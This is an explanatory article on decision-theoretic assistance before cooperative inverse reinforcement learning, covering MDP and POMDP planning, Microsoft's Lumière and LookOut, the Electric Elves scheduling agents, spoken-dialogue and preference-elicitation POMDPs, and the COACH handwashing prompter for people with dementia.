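# Decision-theoretic models of assistance before cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

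## The problem of helping someone whose goal is unknown, and the mathematics it needs

Decision-theoretic assistance is a branch of artificial intelligence that treats helping a person as a decision under uncertainty. The helper, a machine, sees some of what the person does, assigns probabilities to what it cannot see, and takes the action with the best expected result for the person. Doing nothing is usually one of the options. Since the late 1990s, researchers have built such helpers for office software, people with dementia, and robots that share control with a human operator.

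Suppose a person is walking through a building and a helper can open doors for them, but only the person knows the destination. Two doors lie ahead, one to the kitchen and one to the office. Opening the right door saves the person one unit of effort, and opening the wrong one adds two because it swings into their way. If the helper gives the kitchen a probability of 0.6, the kitchen is the best prediction, but the best action is to leave both doors shut. Opening the kitchen door has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, compared with zero for doing nothing. A door is worth opening only if its probability is above two thirds. This threshold depends on the effort saved or added, so the helper cannot find it by prediction alone. Each step the person takes is evidence about the destination, so a helper that waits will choose better, but the person must open any doors they reach while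 it waits.

The penalties for helping differ between settings. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) uses a computer game of this kind in which opening a wrong door is no worse for the person than leaving every door shut. Doing nothing therefore has no advantage, and the helper never does it. In other settings, even good help carries a penalty. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (Boger, Poupart and colleagues, 2005) describes a handwashing aid that loses 4, 5 or 7 points for each prompt, with larger penalties for more detailed prompts, and gains 300 when the person finishes the task.

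### Choice when the state is in view

A helper that knew the destination would face a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the decision-maker always sees the current situation. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard account, in which an MDP has four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the building, a state records where the person stands and which doors are open, and T covers the helper's action followed by the person's next move.

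A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards they bring, either over a fixed number of steps (the horizon) or without end, in which case a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value of an action is the total to expect from taking that action now and choosing optimally ever after:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), where V(s′) = max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

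The best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Computing Q requires V, which is unknown at first, so value iteration estimates both by repetition. It sets V to zero in every state, computes Q for every state and action, and replaces each V(s) with the largest Q-value in s. It then repeats the last two steps until the values barely change.

### Belief

The real helper does not know the destination, so part of the state is out of its sight. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) keeps the four parts above and adds a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The decision-maker now works from a belief b, which gives each state s a probability b(s). After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

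b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum computes the probability of each new state from the old belief and the transition probabilities. The factor O then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely and less to the rest, and the denominator rescales the result so that it adds up to one.

The handwashing aid of Boger and colleagues offers a small case to work through. Its reading of whether the tap is running is right with probability 0.75. Suppose that the aid starts with a belief of 0.5 that the water is on, that nobody touches the tap, and that each error is independent of the last. One "on" report gives

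0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.75

and a second gives

0.75 × 0.75 / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9

Each "on" report triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1, and each "off" report divides them by three. A poor sensor can therefore support a confident belief if there is time for several readings.

Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the belief contains everything in the past that bears on the present state. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the reward for an action is its average over the belief, Σ_s b(s) R(s, a). The most probable state alone is not enough to choose an action. The kitchen is the most probable goal whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.99, but the helper should leave the door alone in the first case and open it in the second.

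### A model of the person

Much of the helper's evidence consists of the person's own actions. If the person takes action u in state s, the probability of each possible goal g changes in proportion to how likely a person with that goal would have been to do so:

new P(g) ∝ old P(g) × P(u | s, g)

The last factor is the model of the person, and without one the helper can learn nothing from watching. A common choice is the noisily rational or Boltzmann model, in which people usually do what serves their goal and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

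P(u | s, g) = exp(K · Q(s, u, g)) / Z(s, g)

Here Q(s, u, g) is the value of action u to a person with goal g who acts optimally afterwards, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Fern and colleagues compute these Q-values as though there were no helper.

The constant K sets how consistently the person chooses the best action. At K = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as K grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. (Fern and colleagues call K a temperature constant, though in physics the temperature would be 1/K.) Suppose the person reaches a fork. The left branch leads to the kitchen in three steps and the office in five, the right branch leads to the office in three and the kitchen in five, and each step costs one unit. A person going to the kitchen turns left with probability 0.73 if K is 0.5, 0.88 if K is 1, and 0.98 if K is 2. If the helper starts by treating the two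 goals as equally likely, it assigns these same probabilities to the kitchen after seeing a left turn. A high K lets the helper infer the goal from fewer actions, but it also makes the person's mistakes more misleading. At K = 2, if someone going to the office absent-mindedly turns left, the helper becomes 98% sure that they are going to the kitchen.

Fern and colleagues assume that people act nearly optimally, which they defend for tasks that are simple but tedious, such as clicking through folders on a computer, where doing well takes no great skill. The assumption would be a bad starting point for someone with dementia at a washbasin, and Boger and colleagues instead set their probabilities by hand, from experience with patients and caregivers. Both models treat the person as part of the environment, described by a set of probabilities, rather than as a second decision-maker with a view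 about the helper. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning changed that in 2016 by making the person a second player in a game.

### What an observation is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected value from seeing an observation before choosing. Write b_o for the belief after observation o. For a single choice, the value of information is

Σ_o Pr(o) max_a Σ_s b_o(s) Q(s, a) − max_a Σ_s b(s) Q(s, a)

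The value of information is never negative, and it is zero when no possible observation would change the choice. At the fork, with even odds, opening a door immediately has an expected score of −0.5, so the helper would do nothing and score zero. After the helper sees the person turn (with K = 1), opening the more probable door has an expected score of 0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 2 = 0.64. Seeing the turn therefore raises the helper's expected score by 0.64, with no penalty for observing it.

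Gathering information often carries a penalty, and a decision-maker then has to look several steps ahead. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent facing two doors, one hiding a tiger (a penalty of 100) and the other a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door with probability 0.85. Opening a door at random is worth −45 on average. After one report the agent is 85% sure where the tiger is, but opening the other door is still worth −6.5 on average, so it should not open yet. The first report alone therefore has no value, because it changes no choice. If a second report agrees, the agent is about 97% sure, and opening the other door is worth about 6.7. The best long-run policy is to listen until one door has two more reports of the tiger than the other. When listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead grows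 to five.

A helper that can ask the person a question is in the same position as the agent, with the person's irritation as the penalty for listening. A POMDP treats asking, opening a door and standing still as the same kind of action. Each changes the world a little and reveals a little, and the planner weighs both effects together. Fern and colleagues argue that helpers often don't need to ask questions, because a person's first few moves reveal the goal. This is true at the fork, but not in a long corridor that leads to every room.

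### Why exact planning is expensive

Planning in an MDP is fast by the standards of computer science. If the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon are all at most n, the work grows as n⁴, according to Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the state is only partially observed. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving them.

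The two direct approaches to the problem both run into exponential growth. The first is to plan for every possible history, since the best action may depend on everything that has happened so far. A helper with five actions, watching a person who has nine, faces up to 45¹⁰ histories after ten rounds, or about 34 quadrillion. The second is to plan over a grid of possible beliefs. If probabilities move in steps of 0.1, the grid has 66 points for three possible destinations and about 63 billion for fifty. Researchers call these obstacles the curse of history and the curse of dimensionality, respectively.

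Settling for a nearly optimal policy does not help in the worst case. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, review proofs that coming within a fixed margin of the optimal value is also PSPACE-hard. But the worst cases are peculiar, and in some of them the decision-maker gets no evidence about the hidden state. Golowich and colleagues show that planning takes much less time, though still not polynomial time, when every observation is at least somewhat informative. Dobson and colleagues reach a similar result from a weaker condition, that whatever the hidden state, a guess based on the latest observation alone must be right with at least some fixed probability. That probability is 0.75 for the tap sensor, but only one in fifty, no better than blind guessing, for a person seen in a corridor that leads to fifty destinations. The bound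 on planning time rises steeply as the probability falls.

Planners can also reduce computation by exploiting the fact that information has high value at some beliefs and little at others. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, use that variation to decide at which beliefs a planner should reason about observations. The amount of computation also depends on the number of possible goals. With only two, the belief about the goal is a single number, and a fine grid over it requires little computation.

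### Goal, mental state and utility function

So far the helper has been unsure only of the destination. It may also be unsure of the person's mental state or utility function, and a different part of the model represents each kind of uncertainty.

In the hidden-goal Markov decision process (MDP), which dates from 2006 and 2007, only the person's goal is hidden from the assistant. The goal is one item from a list, such as a room, a recipe or a folder. Each goal has its own reward function and its own pattern of behaviour. If the person named the goal, the problem would be an ordinary MDP.

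A helper may know what a person is trying to do but not know their mental state. In the model of Boger and colleagues, the task is always handwashing, but the aid does not know whether the person's responsiveness, the tendency to act on a prompt, is low or high. This uncertainty affects the transition probabilities, because the same prompt leads to different results with different people. A helper can learn someone's destination without acting, but the surest way to learn how someone responds to prompts is to give one.

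A utility function assigns a number to every outcome and so fixes the trade-offs between them. Two people walking to the same kitchen may disagree about how many saved steps make up for one interruption. As with a hidden goal, the helper is uncertain about the reward function, but it can seldom work from a short list of candidates because the weights on steps and interruptions can take any value. Watching someone walk to the kitchen reveals little about these weights. The helper needs to see the person choose between saving effort and avoiding interruptions, or to ask.

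Fern and colleagues suggest that a helper should infer a person's goals and responsiveness together. For example, a person who ignores a door that the helper has just opened may be going somewhere else, may not have noticed, or may prefer to open doors unaided. If the helper's model treats only the destination as uncertain, it must take the ignored door as evidence of a different destination in all three cases.

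## 1998 to 2007: computing when to help, what to ask and what the user wants

Software can record every click, keystroke and pause a user makes. In 1993 a group at Microsoft Research began Lumière, a project that used such records to estimate what help a person needed and whether they would welcome it. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes the group's prototype for the Excel spreadsheet program and the commercial assistant that grew out of it.

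### Inferring needs from clicks and pauses

The group first tested how well human experts could help users. People with different levels of skill worked through set tasks in Excel, believing that an experimental help system was following them. The advice came from experts in another room, who watched a copy of the screen and typed it without knowing what the tasks were. The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they were usually unsure and sometimes confused at first. Bad advice did more harm than the group had expected. People read it carefully even when it was wrong, and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right, and gave more advice like it.

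A program can make the same mistake if its model of the person leaves out the effect of its own advice. It will then treat someone's interest in a feature it has just recommended as evidence that they already wanted that feature. The experts learned with practice to offer advice less often, to word it conditionally and to break it into small steps.

The sessions also showed which behaviour to look for. Someone who opens one menu after another is probably searching for a command. Someone who undoes an action, or closes a dialog box without using it, probably got an effect they did not want. A sudden pause after a burst of activity may mean that the user is stuck. A long series of commands suggests that the user doesn't know the shortcut.

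Lumière combined this evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows mark direct influences and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. In one part of the network, the person's expertise and the difficulty of the task influence whether they would welcome help. Wanting help then makes both a pause and a search through menus more likely. A distraction can also cause a pause, so a pause alone is weak evidence. Suppose that a person wants help 20% of the time, and that they pause with probability 0.6 when they want help and 0.2 when they do not. After a pause, the probability that they want help is

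0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.43

If the probabilities of a menu search are 0.5 and 0.1, and the two signs are otherwise independent, seeing a search as well raises the probability to 0.79.

People change goals as they work, so evidence about their goals goes out of date. A network with a separate copy of the goal for every moment can represent this, but it needs much more computation. For the Excel prototype, experts instead specified how long each kind of evidence kept its full weight and how quickly that weight then declined. In some cases they gave the evidence a half-life, measured in actions since the event.

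Excel did not report anything as complex as a search through menus. The Horvitz group needed a special version of the program that reported simpler events, such as menus visited, dialog boxes opened and cells selected. They then wrote a small language for defining larger patterns, such as several events in a given order within a set time, or no action for a set number of seconds.

The finished prototype covered about 40 problems that people have with Excel. It also recognised about 600 terms in typed questions and combined this evidence with evidence from the person's actions. It calculated the probability of each possible need and, separately, the probability that the person wanted help at that moment. When this second probability passed a threshold, a small window offered advice. People could adjust the threshold with a control in the window. In one example, the window appeared after someone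 searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. If people ignored the window, it closed after a brief apology, and Lumière made no further offer until its list of likely topics changed.

Microsoft released a descendant of Lumière in January 1997 as the Office Assistant, an animated character that was a paperclip by default. The Assistant covered up to thousands of goals in each Office program, but its models were shallower than Lumière's. It kept no profile of the person's skill, considered only a few recent events, and analysed typed words separately from actions. It also left out Lumière's use of probability to decide when to interrupt with an offer of help. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it showed what it had inferred about the person's needs only when the person asked. Their paper gives no figures for how often either system guessed correctly.

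### When to act, ask or wait

Users set Lumière's threshold themselves. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) showed how to calculate it from the consequences of being right or wrong. Its example was LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that they would want to look at their calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

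The calculation needs a utility between 0 and 1 for each of four outcomes, since the person may or may not have the goal and the helper may or may not act. If p is the probability that the person has the goal, the expected utilities are

EU(act) = p · u(act, goal) + (1 − p) · u(act, no goal)

EU(wait) = p · u(wait, goal) + (1 − p) · u(wait, no goal)

Let L be the loss from acting when the person does not have the goal, u(wait, no goal) − u(act, no goal), and let G be the gain from acting when they do, u(act, goal) − u(wait, goal). The two expected utilities are equal when

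p* = L / (L + G)

and the helper should act when p is above p*. For the doors in the building, L was 2 and G was 1, which gives the threshold of two thirds.

Suppose that acting is worth 1 if the person has the goal and 0 if they do not, while waiting is worth 0.4 if they have it and 0.9 if they do not. Then L is 0.9, G is 0.6, and the threshold is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. A larger screen can lower the threshold because an unwanted calendar window gets in the way less. If the utility of acting when the person does not have the goal rises from 0 to 0.3, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If the person is instead in a hurry, and the utility of waiting when they have the goal drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold also falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Someone deep in another task minds an interruption more, which raises the threshold.

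Horvitz then adds the option of asking. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but less useful than a wanted action that comes without a question. Suppose that asking is worth 0.8 if the person has the goal and 0.7 if they do not. Waiting is then best when p is below 0.33, asking is best from 0.33 to 0.78, and acting is best above 0.78. The three probabilities from the Lumière example fall into three different ranges:

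| Evidence that the person wants help | Probability | Value of waiting | Value of asking | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | **0.80** | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| A pause | 0.43 | 0.69 | **0.74** | 0.43 |
| A pause and a menu search | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.78 | **0.79** |

Asking helps most when p is 0.6. Waiting and acting are then both worth 0.6, while asking is worth 0.76. If questions irritated people enough to lower both utilities of asking by more than 0.16, asking would never be the best choice.

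This rule covers a single choice, so the two utilities of asking have to summarize everything that follows the question, including the chance that the person doesn't answer. Later work on hidden goals used the QMDP rule, which also averages over what the person might want, but with many goals and with values calculated over several future steps.

LookOut also had ways to limit the damage from a wrong guess. If a message did not make the day of a meeting clear, LookOut showed the relevant week and left the rest to the person. If nobody answered its question, it withdrew after a wait, which was longer when the goal was more probable. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before they turned to their calendar. This time rose with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. People could enter their own utilities or directly set the thresholds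 for asking and acting. The paper describes a working design and does not test whether people scheduled meetings faster or more happily with it.

### Electric Elves: when nobody answers

An unanswered question matters more when other people are waiting for the result, as they were in Electric Elves. This system, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, gave each member of a research group a software agent called Friday. A Friday could reschedule its owner's meetings, volunteer its owner to give a presentation, order the owner's lunch and report where the owner was. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version failed and what replaced it.

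The first Fridays learned rules from examples using C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen features of the situation and asked its owner what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. One tree then predicted the right action, and another predicted whether to ask. Early tests went well, but in practice a Friday that had learned to ask would wait indefinitely for an answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. The group therefore had Friday make the decision itself if it got no answer within five minutes.

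The Friday agents made some serious mistakes. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. It also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when he did not answer in time. Another Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

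The learned rules did not account for how much harm a wrong decision would do, and they treated each five-minute delay separately. The fixed limit also did not depend on how quickly people could reply. Scerri and colleagues estimate that people took an average of five minutes to answer a message on their office computer and an hour to answer one on a handheld device. If the chance of a reply is the same in every minute, as they assume, 63% of people at their desks will have answered within five minutes, but only 8% of those with a handheld. A Friday that asked a user away from the office for permission would therefore nearly always act before getting an answer.

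To plan for missing answers, Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of whole sequences of actions, such as asking, waiting, delaying the meeting and then deciding alone. Let Q_person and Q_helper be the values of a decision by the person and by Friday, let W(t) be the cost to everyone else of waiting until time t, and let ρ be the chance of a reply per minute. If Friday asks and takes the decision back at time T, the expected value is

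∫₀ᵀ ρe^(−ρt) (Q_person − W(t)) dt + e^(−ρT) (Q_helper − W(T))

The integral covers replies that arrive before T, and the last term covers the case in which none does. Differentiating with respect to T shows that waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

ρ (Q_person − Q_helper) > W′(T)

The left side is the chance of a reply in the next minute multiplied by the improvement it would bring, and the right side is the loss from waiting that minute. If the person's decision is worth 30 points more than Friday's, waiting another minute is worth losing up to 6 points when the person is at their desk, but only half a point when they have a handheld. If the total loss from waiting grows faster and faster, Friday should eventually decide alone, but if it grows at a constant rate and waiting was worthwhile to begin with, Friday should keep waiting for a reply.

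Delaying the meeting by 15 minutes has its own cost, but it reduces the cost of waiting and gives the person more time to reply. It helps most when a reply is neither almost certain nor very unlikely. For a small meeting in which the person takes an active part, Scerri and colleagues calculated these values:

| Where the person is | Decide alone | Ask and wait forever | Ask, then decide alone | Ask, delay, then decide alone |
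|---|---|---|---|---|
| In their office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| At the meeting place | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 |

The enormous losses follow from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. Asking first is much better than deciding alone in all three places, but the two are equal at 14.6 for a large meeting where the person is a passive participant and is away from the department.

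People move about while Friday waits, so the best sequence of actions can change partway through. The group therefore modelled each meeting as an MDP with 2,800 states, most of them needed to divide time finely. Each state recorded the person's location, any reply, the time and the status of the meeting. The reward was the value of the meeting and of the person's presence, minus penalties for keeping people waiting, rescheduling and asking. The penalty for rescheduling a fourth time was infinite, which ruled out another series of 50 delays. Value iteration computed the best action for every state. The resulting sequences mostly matched those from the simpler calculation, although Friday often delayed a meeting before asking. Since both methods used similar estimates, their agreement does not show that the estimates were right.

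Ten people used the new Fridays between June and December 2000. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, from fewer than 20 for some people to more than 250 for others. About half of most people's meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. In seven auctions to choose a speaker for the group's research meetings, Friday picked the speaker five times and a person twice. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the serious mistakes happened again, and that the remaining errors were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. These results are encouraging, but they come from comparing two versions used one after the other, in a group that included the system's designers.

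The group also varied the numbers in the reward function. Friday seldom asked when the penalty for rescheduling was low, because mistakes then mattered little, or when it was very high, because leaving the meeting alone was then clearly right. It asked most often between these extremes. For the auctions, where the penalties hardly varied, the group replaced the MDP with three lines of code that asked for a while and then decided. In the three auctions they compared, the MDP stopped with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left, and the short program stopped with 26%, 20% and 23% left.

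Some people wanted more control than the reward function gave them. Scerri and colleagues let them add rules, for example that Friday must never move a meeting to lunchtime or must always ask in certain situations. Ten such rules removed 1,180 of 2,760 states in a version of the meeting model and made planning 28% faster. People also adapted to their agents, and some arrived a minute or two early so that Friday would not treat them as late and delay the meeting. The MDP could not represent this adaptation because it described people's movements by fixed probabilities.

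The MDP also treated the person's location as enough to predict whether they would attend. It did not maintain a belief about their intentions, and it assumed that any answer they gave was correct.

### Hidden intentions in spoken dialogue

Neither assumption works for a machine that takes spoken requests, because speech recognisers get words wrong. Earlier dialogue managers often used an MDP whose state was the system's own record of the conversation. In *Spoken Dialog Management for Robots*, Roy, Pineau and Thrun (2000) instead made the person's intention the state. The model is a POMDP because the intention is hidden and the recogniser's output is only evidence about it. They developed it for a robot intended for a nursing home.

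The robot can carry out a request or ask the person to confirm it. As with listening in the tiger problem, a planner that works from beliefs will ask more questions when the speech recogniser gets worse, without any change to its rules. Roy and colleagues found that the POMDP manager did this in their experiments, and that it made fewer mistakes than an MDP manager under the same noise. In *Spoken Dialogue Management as Planning and Acting under Uncertainty*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2001) built a similar model in which the person's intentions are part of the hidden state, and argued that MDP managers get worse quickly as those intentions become harder to identify.

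In 2007 Jason Williams and Steve Young generalised this approach. They divided the hidden state into the person's goal, what the person had just said, and the history of the conversation. A fixed model of the person gives the probability of each possible reply, given the goal and the machine's last question. This separates speech recognition errors from changes of goal, either of which could explain a surprising report from the recogniser. Because a travel service can have thousands of possible goals, Williams and Young also simplified the planning problem to consider only whether the most likely goal is correct.

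### A hidden utility function

Knowing a user's request is often not enough to determine how good each action is, although dialogue managers are designed as if it were. A patient may want the best treatment, but which one is best depends on how they weigh a longer life against side effects. People find it hard to put numbers on such outcomes, so a helper should ask only about the ones that could change its advice.

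*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program that starts with a probability distribution over possible utility functions. The program computes the value of information for each possible question, asks the question with the highest value, and updates the distribution after the answer. It stops and makes a recommendation when the expected loss of utility from the remaining uncertainty falls below a set limit.

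Choosing one question at a time can go wrong, as the tiger problem showed, because a question may be worth nothing by itself and a great deal together with the next one. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, therefore planned the whole series. The hidden state in his model is the person's utility function u, whose values lie between 0 and 1 and stay the same throughout. The system can ask a question or make a final decision d, which leads to outcome s with probability Pr_d(s). The value of deciding now is

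EU(d, P) = Σ_s Pr_d(s) E_P[u(s)]

where E_P[u(s)] is the average utility of s under the current belief P. Only these averages matter for the final decision, although the rest of the belief matters for choosing questions.

The questions are standard gambles. The system asks whether the person prefers outcome s for certain to a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst with probability 1 − l. A yes means that u(s) is probably at least l, but people sometimes answer wrongly, and in the experiments each answer had a 3% chance of being wrong. If the belief initially spreads u(s) evenly from 0 to 1, a yes to the question with l = 0.5 gives the upper half a probability of 0.97 and raises the average of u(s) from 0.5 to 0.735.

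Each question q has a penalty c for the effort of answering it. If P_r is the belief after answer r, the value of asking q and then continuing in the best way is

Q(q, P) = −c + γ Σ_r Pr(r | q, P) V(P_r)

V(P) is the value of the best option, which may be another question or a final decision. The system keeps asking until some decision is worth more than any question.

Boutilier's example shows the difference this makes. There are seven outcomes, and the first six are arranged in a circle. The person likes two neighbouring outcomes in the circle and gives each a utility between 0.9 and 1. The other four in the circle have utilities below 0.1. The system doesn't know which pair the person likes, and all six pairs are equally likely. It can choose any of these pairs and get one of its two outcomes at random, or take the seventh outcome, which is certain and has a utility between 0.7 and 0.8.

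Without any questions, each pair is worth 0.35 on average and the seventh outcome is worth 0.75. If the system asks about outcome six and the person likes it, two pairs remain possible. Each is worth 0.725 on average, so the seventh outcome is still the best choice. The first question has no value by itself, so a system that looks only one question ahead takes the safe seventh outcome. But a second question would identify the right pair, which is worth 0.95. If the person does not like outcome six, four pairs remain, and two more questions identify the right one. The system needs 2.67 questions on average, which reduces the expected total by about 0.05 at a penalty of 0.02 per question. If all answers are correct, the expected total with questions is about 0.90, compared with 0.75 without them.

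Finding such plans took a lot of computation, because both the utility function and l can take infinitely many values. Boutilier represented beliefs as mixtures of uniform distributions, each covering a range of utilities. Each answer could double the number of distributions, to as many as 1,024 after ten questions, so the program dropped those with low probability. It then approximated the value of each kind of question with a quadratic function, which it improved through repeated updates. Most of this computation happened before anyone used the system.

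With four outcomes and six possible decisions, the first 64,000 updates took 83 seconds and the next 160,000 took 3.3 hours. The average error, measured by how much a further update would change the estimated values, was about 2.5%. This does not show how good the advice was. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each update took 0.57 seconds, so 240,000 would take about 38 hours. Choosing the next question then took only a few hundredths of a second.

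Boutilier also tried the method on bidding for four goods at once. Each good had three possible bids, which made 81 combinations, and the person could end up with any of 16 sets of goods. A person may value two goods only as a pair, so each set needs its own utility. The three bids had prices of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 on the utility scale and won with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.85 respectively.

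The programs usually asked few questions, but they sometimes got stuck in loops or asked about a utility that could no longer change the decision. Boutilier blamed the quadratic formula, which sometimes overestimated a question's value. All the answers were simulated from the assumed model, so the experiments did not test whether people answer standard gambles with a steady 3% error rate. These gambles require fine comparisons between outcomes and odds, so errors are likely to be more common when the two options are close in value.

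Boutilier's model shares its main idea with later work on reward uncertainty, including cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The machine tries to maximise the person's utility function without knowing it, and uses the person's behaviour as evidence. But the person can only answer questions, and cannot act in the world, volunteer information, or phrase an answer to teach the machine more. The interaction also ends with the machine's decision, so the machine cannot learn from the person's reaction. Boutilier does suggest a game-theoretic extension, but for a system that maximises its own profit while the customer tries to hide their preferences.

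A helper can also learn about preferences without asking. In 2006 Bowen Hui and Craig Boutilier described a text-editing assistant that inferred from a person's behaviour how easily they became frustrated or distracted, and how much they wanted help or preferred to work alone. It used these estimates to decide whether to offer a suggestion. The prompting aid for people with dementia, which was reformulated as a POMDP during the same years, had to make similar inferences about people who might not be able to answer questions.

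## 2001 to 2005: the handwashing prompter for people with dementia becomes a POMDP

Someone with dementia may be able to turn a tap, press a soap dispenser and use a towel, but still fail to wash their hands because they lose track of the order. Usually a caregiver, often a relative, stands beside them and names each step. Mihailidis, Fernie and Barbenel (2001) describe the resulting loss of dignity, which is worst when a relative has to help with the toilet. Caregiving takes more work as dementia advances, and according to Boger, Hoey and colleagues, caregivers generally reach a point where they can no longer cope and the person moves permanently into a care home.

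Mihailidis and colleagues cite a study in which caregivers gave more prompts and praise to five people with dementia, aged 85 to 95. The five had been completing daily activities appropriately 41% of the time in the morning and 31% in the afternoon. With the extra prompts and praise, these figures rose to 81% and 72%, and they stayed close to that at follow-up. The sample was small, but the size of the change explains why engineers wanted a machine that could do some of the prompting.

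Prompting devices already existed for people with brain injuries. Most named a step and waited for the user to press a key after finishing it. A person with advanced dementia may forget both the step and the key press, so a device for them has to detect what they have done without their input.

### The first COACH

Mihailidis and colleagues built such an aid for handwashing and named it COACH (Cognitive Orthosis for Assisting aCtivities in the Home). A camera above the sink located a patterned bracelet on the person's wrist about four times a second, and a mat on the floor detected whether they were still standing there. A neural network trained on 182 examples identified the handwashing step from the position of the hand. It was right 84% of the time, and most of its errors occurred because a hand at the tap may be turning the water on or off. The team handled this with a hand-written rule,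 based on the assumption that nobody turns the water off before turning it on.

COACH then searched a library of acceptable sequences for one that fitted the steps so far. If the person changed the order in a way that still led to clean hands, it switched to another sequence. If they stalled or made a mistake, it played a recorded prompt at one of three levels of detail. The most general prompt for the soap was just an instruction to use it. The next added that it was in front of them, and the most detailed began with the person's name and mentioned the pink soap in the bottle. The starting level depended on a running average of the person's past success with that step, but if their success had fallen steeply over the last five attempts, COACH went straight to the most detailed prompt. If no prompt worked, it called a caregiver.

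Ten people with moderate to severe dementia used this version in a 60-day trial. They completed about 25% more handwashing steps without a caregiver's help when the device was present, and individual gains ranged from about 10% to 45%.

COACH's rules had limits that more rules could not easily fix. Once a reading passed a confidence threshold, COACH treated it as certain, so one wrong reading could put it on the wrong step. Its running average also did not account for uncertainty, so one success in one attempt and twenty in twenty both came to 100%. Designers had to foresee every situation, and they had not written a procedure for guiding someone through the rinsing again. If a person went back to the soap late in the task, COACH detected the mistake but could only call a caregiver. Boger and colleagues therefore replaced the rules with a model of the whole task, from which a planner could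 compute what to do in any situation.

### The model of the task and the person

The model starts from a plan graph, a diagram of the orders in which a person can successfully wash their hands. They can begin with the tap or the soap, must then rinse, and can finish by drying their hands and turning off the water in either order. Each of its eleven points, lettered A to K, stands for the steps completed so far. The rest of the state describes the surroundings, the history of prompting and the person:

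| Part of the state | What it records |
|---|---|
| Surroundings | Where the hands are (tap, soap, towel, sink, water or away); whether the water is on |
| Progress | The latest step completed; the furthest step reached; whether the current step is a repeat; whether the person is moving towards the next one |
| Prompting so far | Number of prompts for this step; time waited since the last; its subject and level of detail; how often the person has gone back a step |
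| The person | Responsiveness, low or high |

The model is Markov, so the present state has to include anything in the past that affects the person's reaction. The state therefore counts prompts and waiting time. The longer the aid has waited, the less likely the person is to complete the step unprompted, and each failed prompt makes them less likely to complete it at all.

The hand-set probabilities came from one researcher's extensive observation of a professional caregiver guiding ten people with dementia. Boger, Hoey and colleagues give the example of someone who has not yet turned on the water. Without a prompt, the chance of the person doing so falls steadily. A prompt raises it, and a detailed prompt raises it more. The model includes a short delay for the person to take in the words, after which the chance declines again because they may have forgotten them. These assumptions are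 sensible for an average patient, but individuals can differ greatly. In *The Use of an Intelligent Prompting System for People with Dementia*, Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues report that when they later tested an MDP version with a woman who had severe Alzheimer's disease, she responded positively to only 6% of its 325 prompts.

Responsiveness is the model's way of allowing for such differences. It stays fixed while the person washes, and the aid can learn about it only from their reactions. Suppose that a highly responsive person acts on a prompt with probability 0.8 and an unresponsive one with probability 0.4, and that the aid starts with even odds. If the person ignores a prompt, the probability that they are highly responsive falls to

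0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

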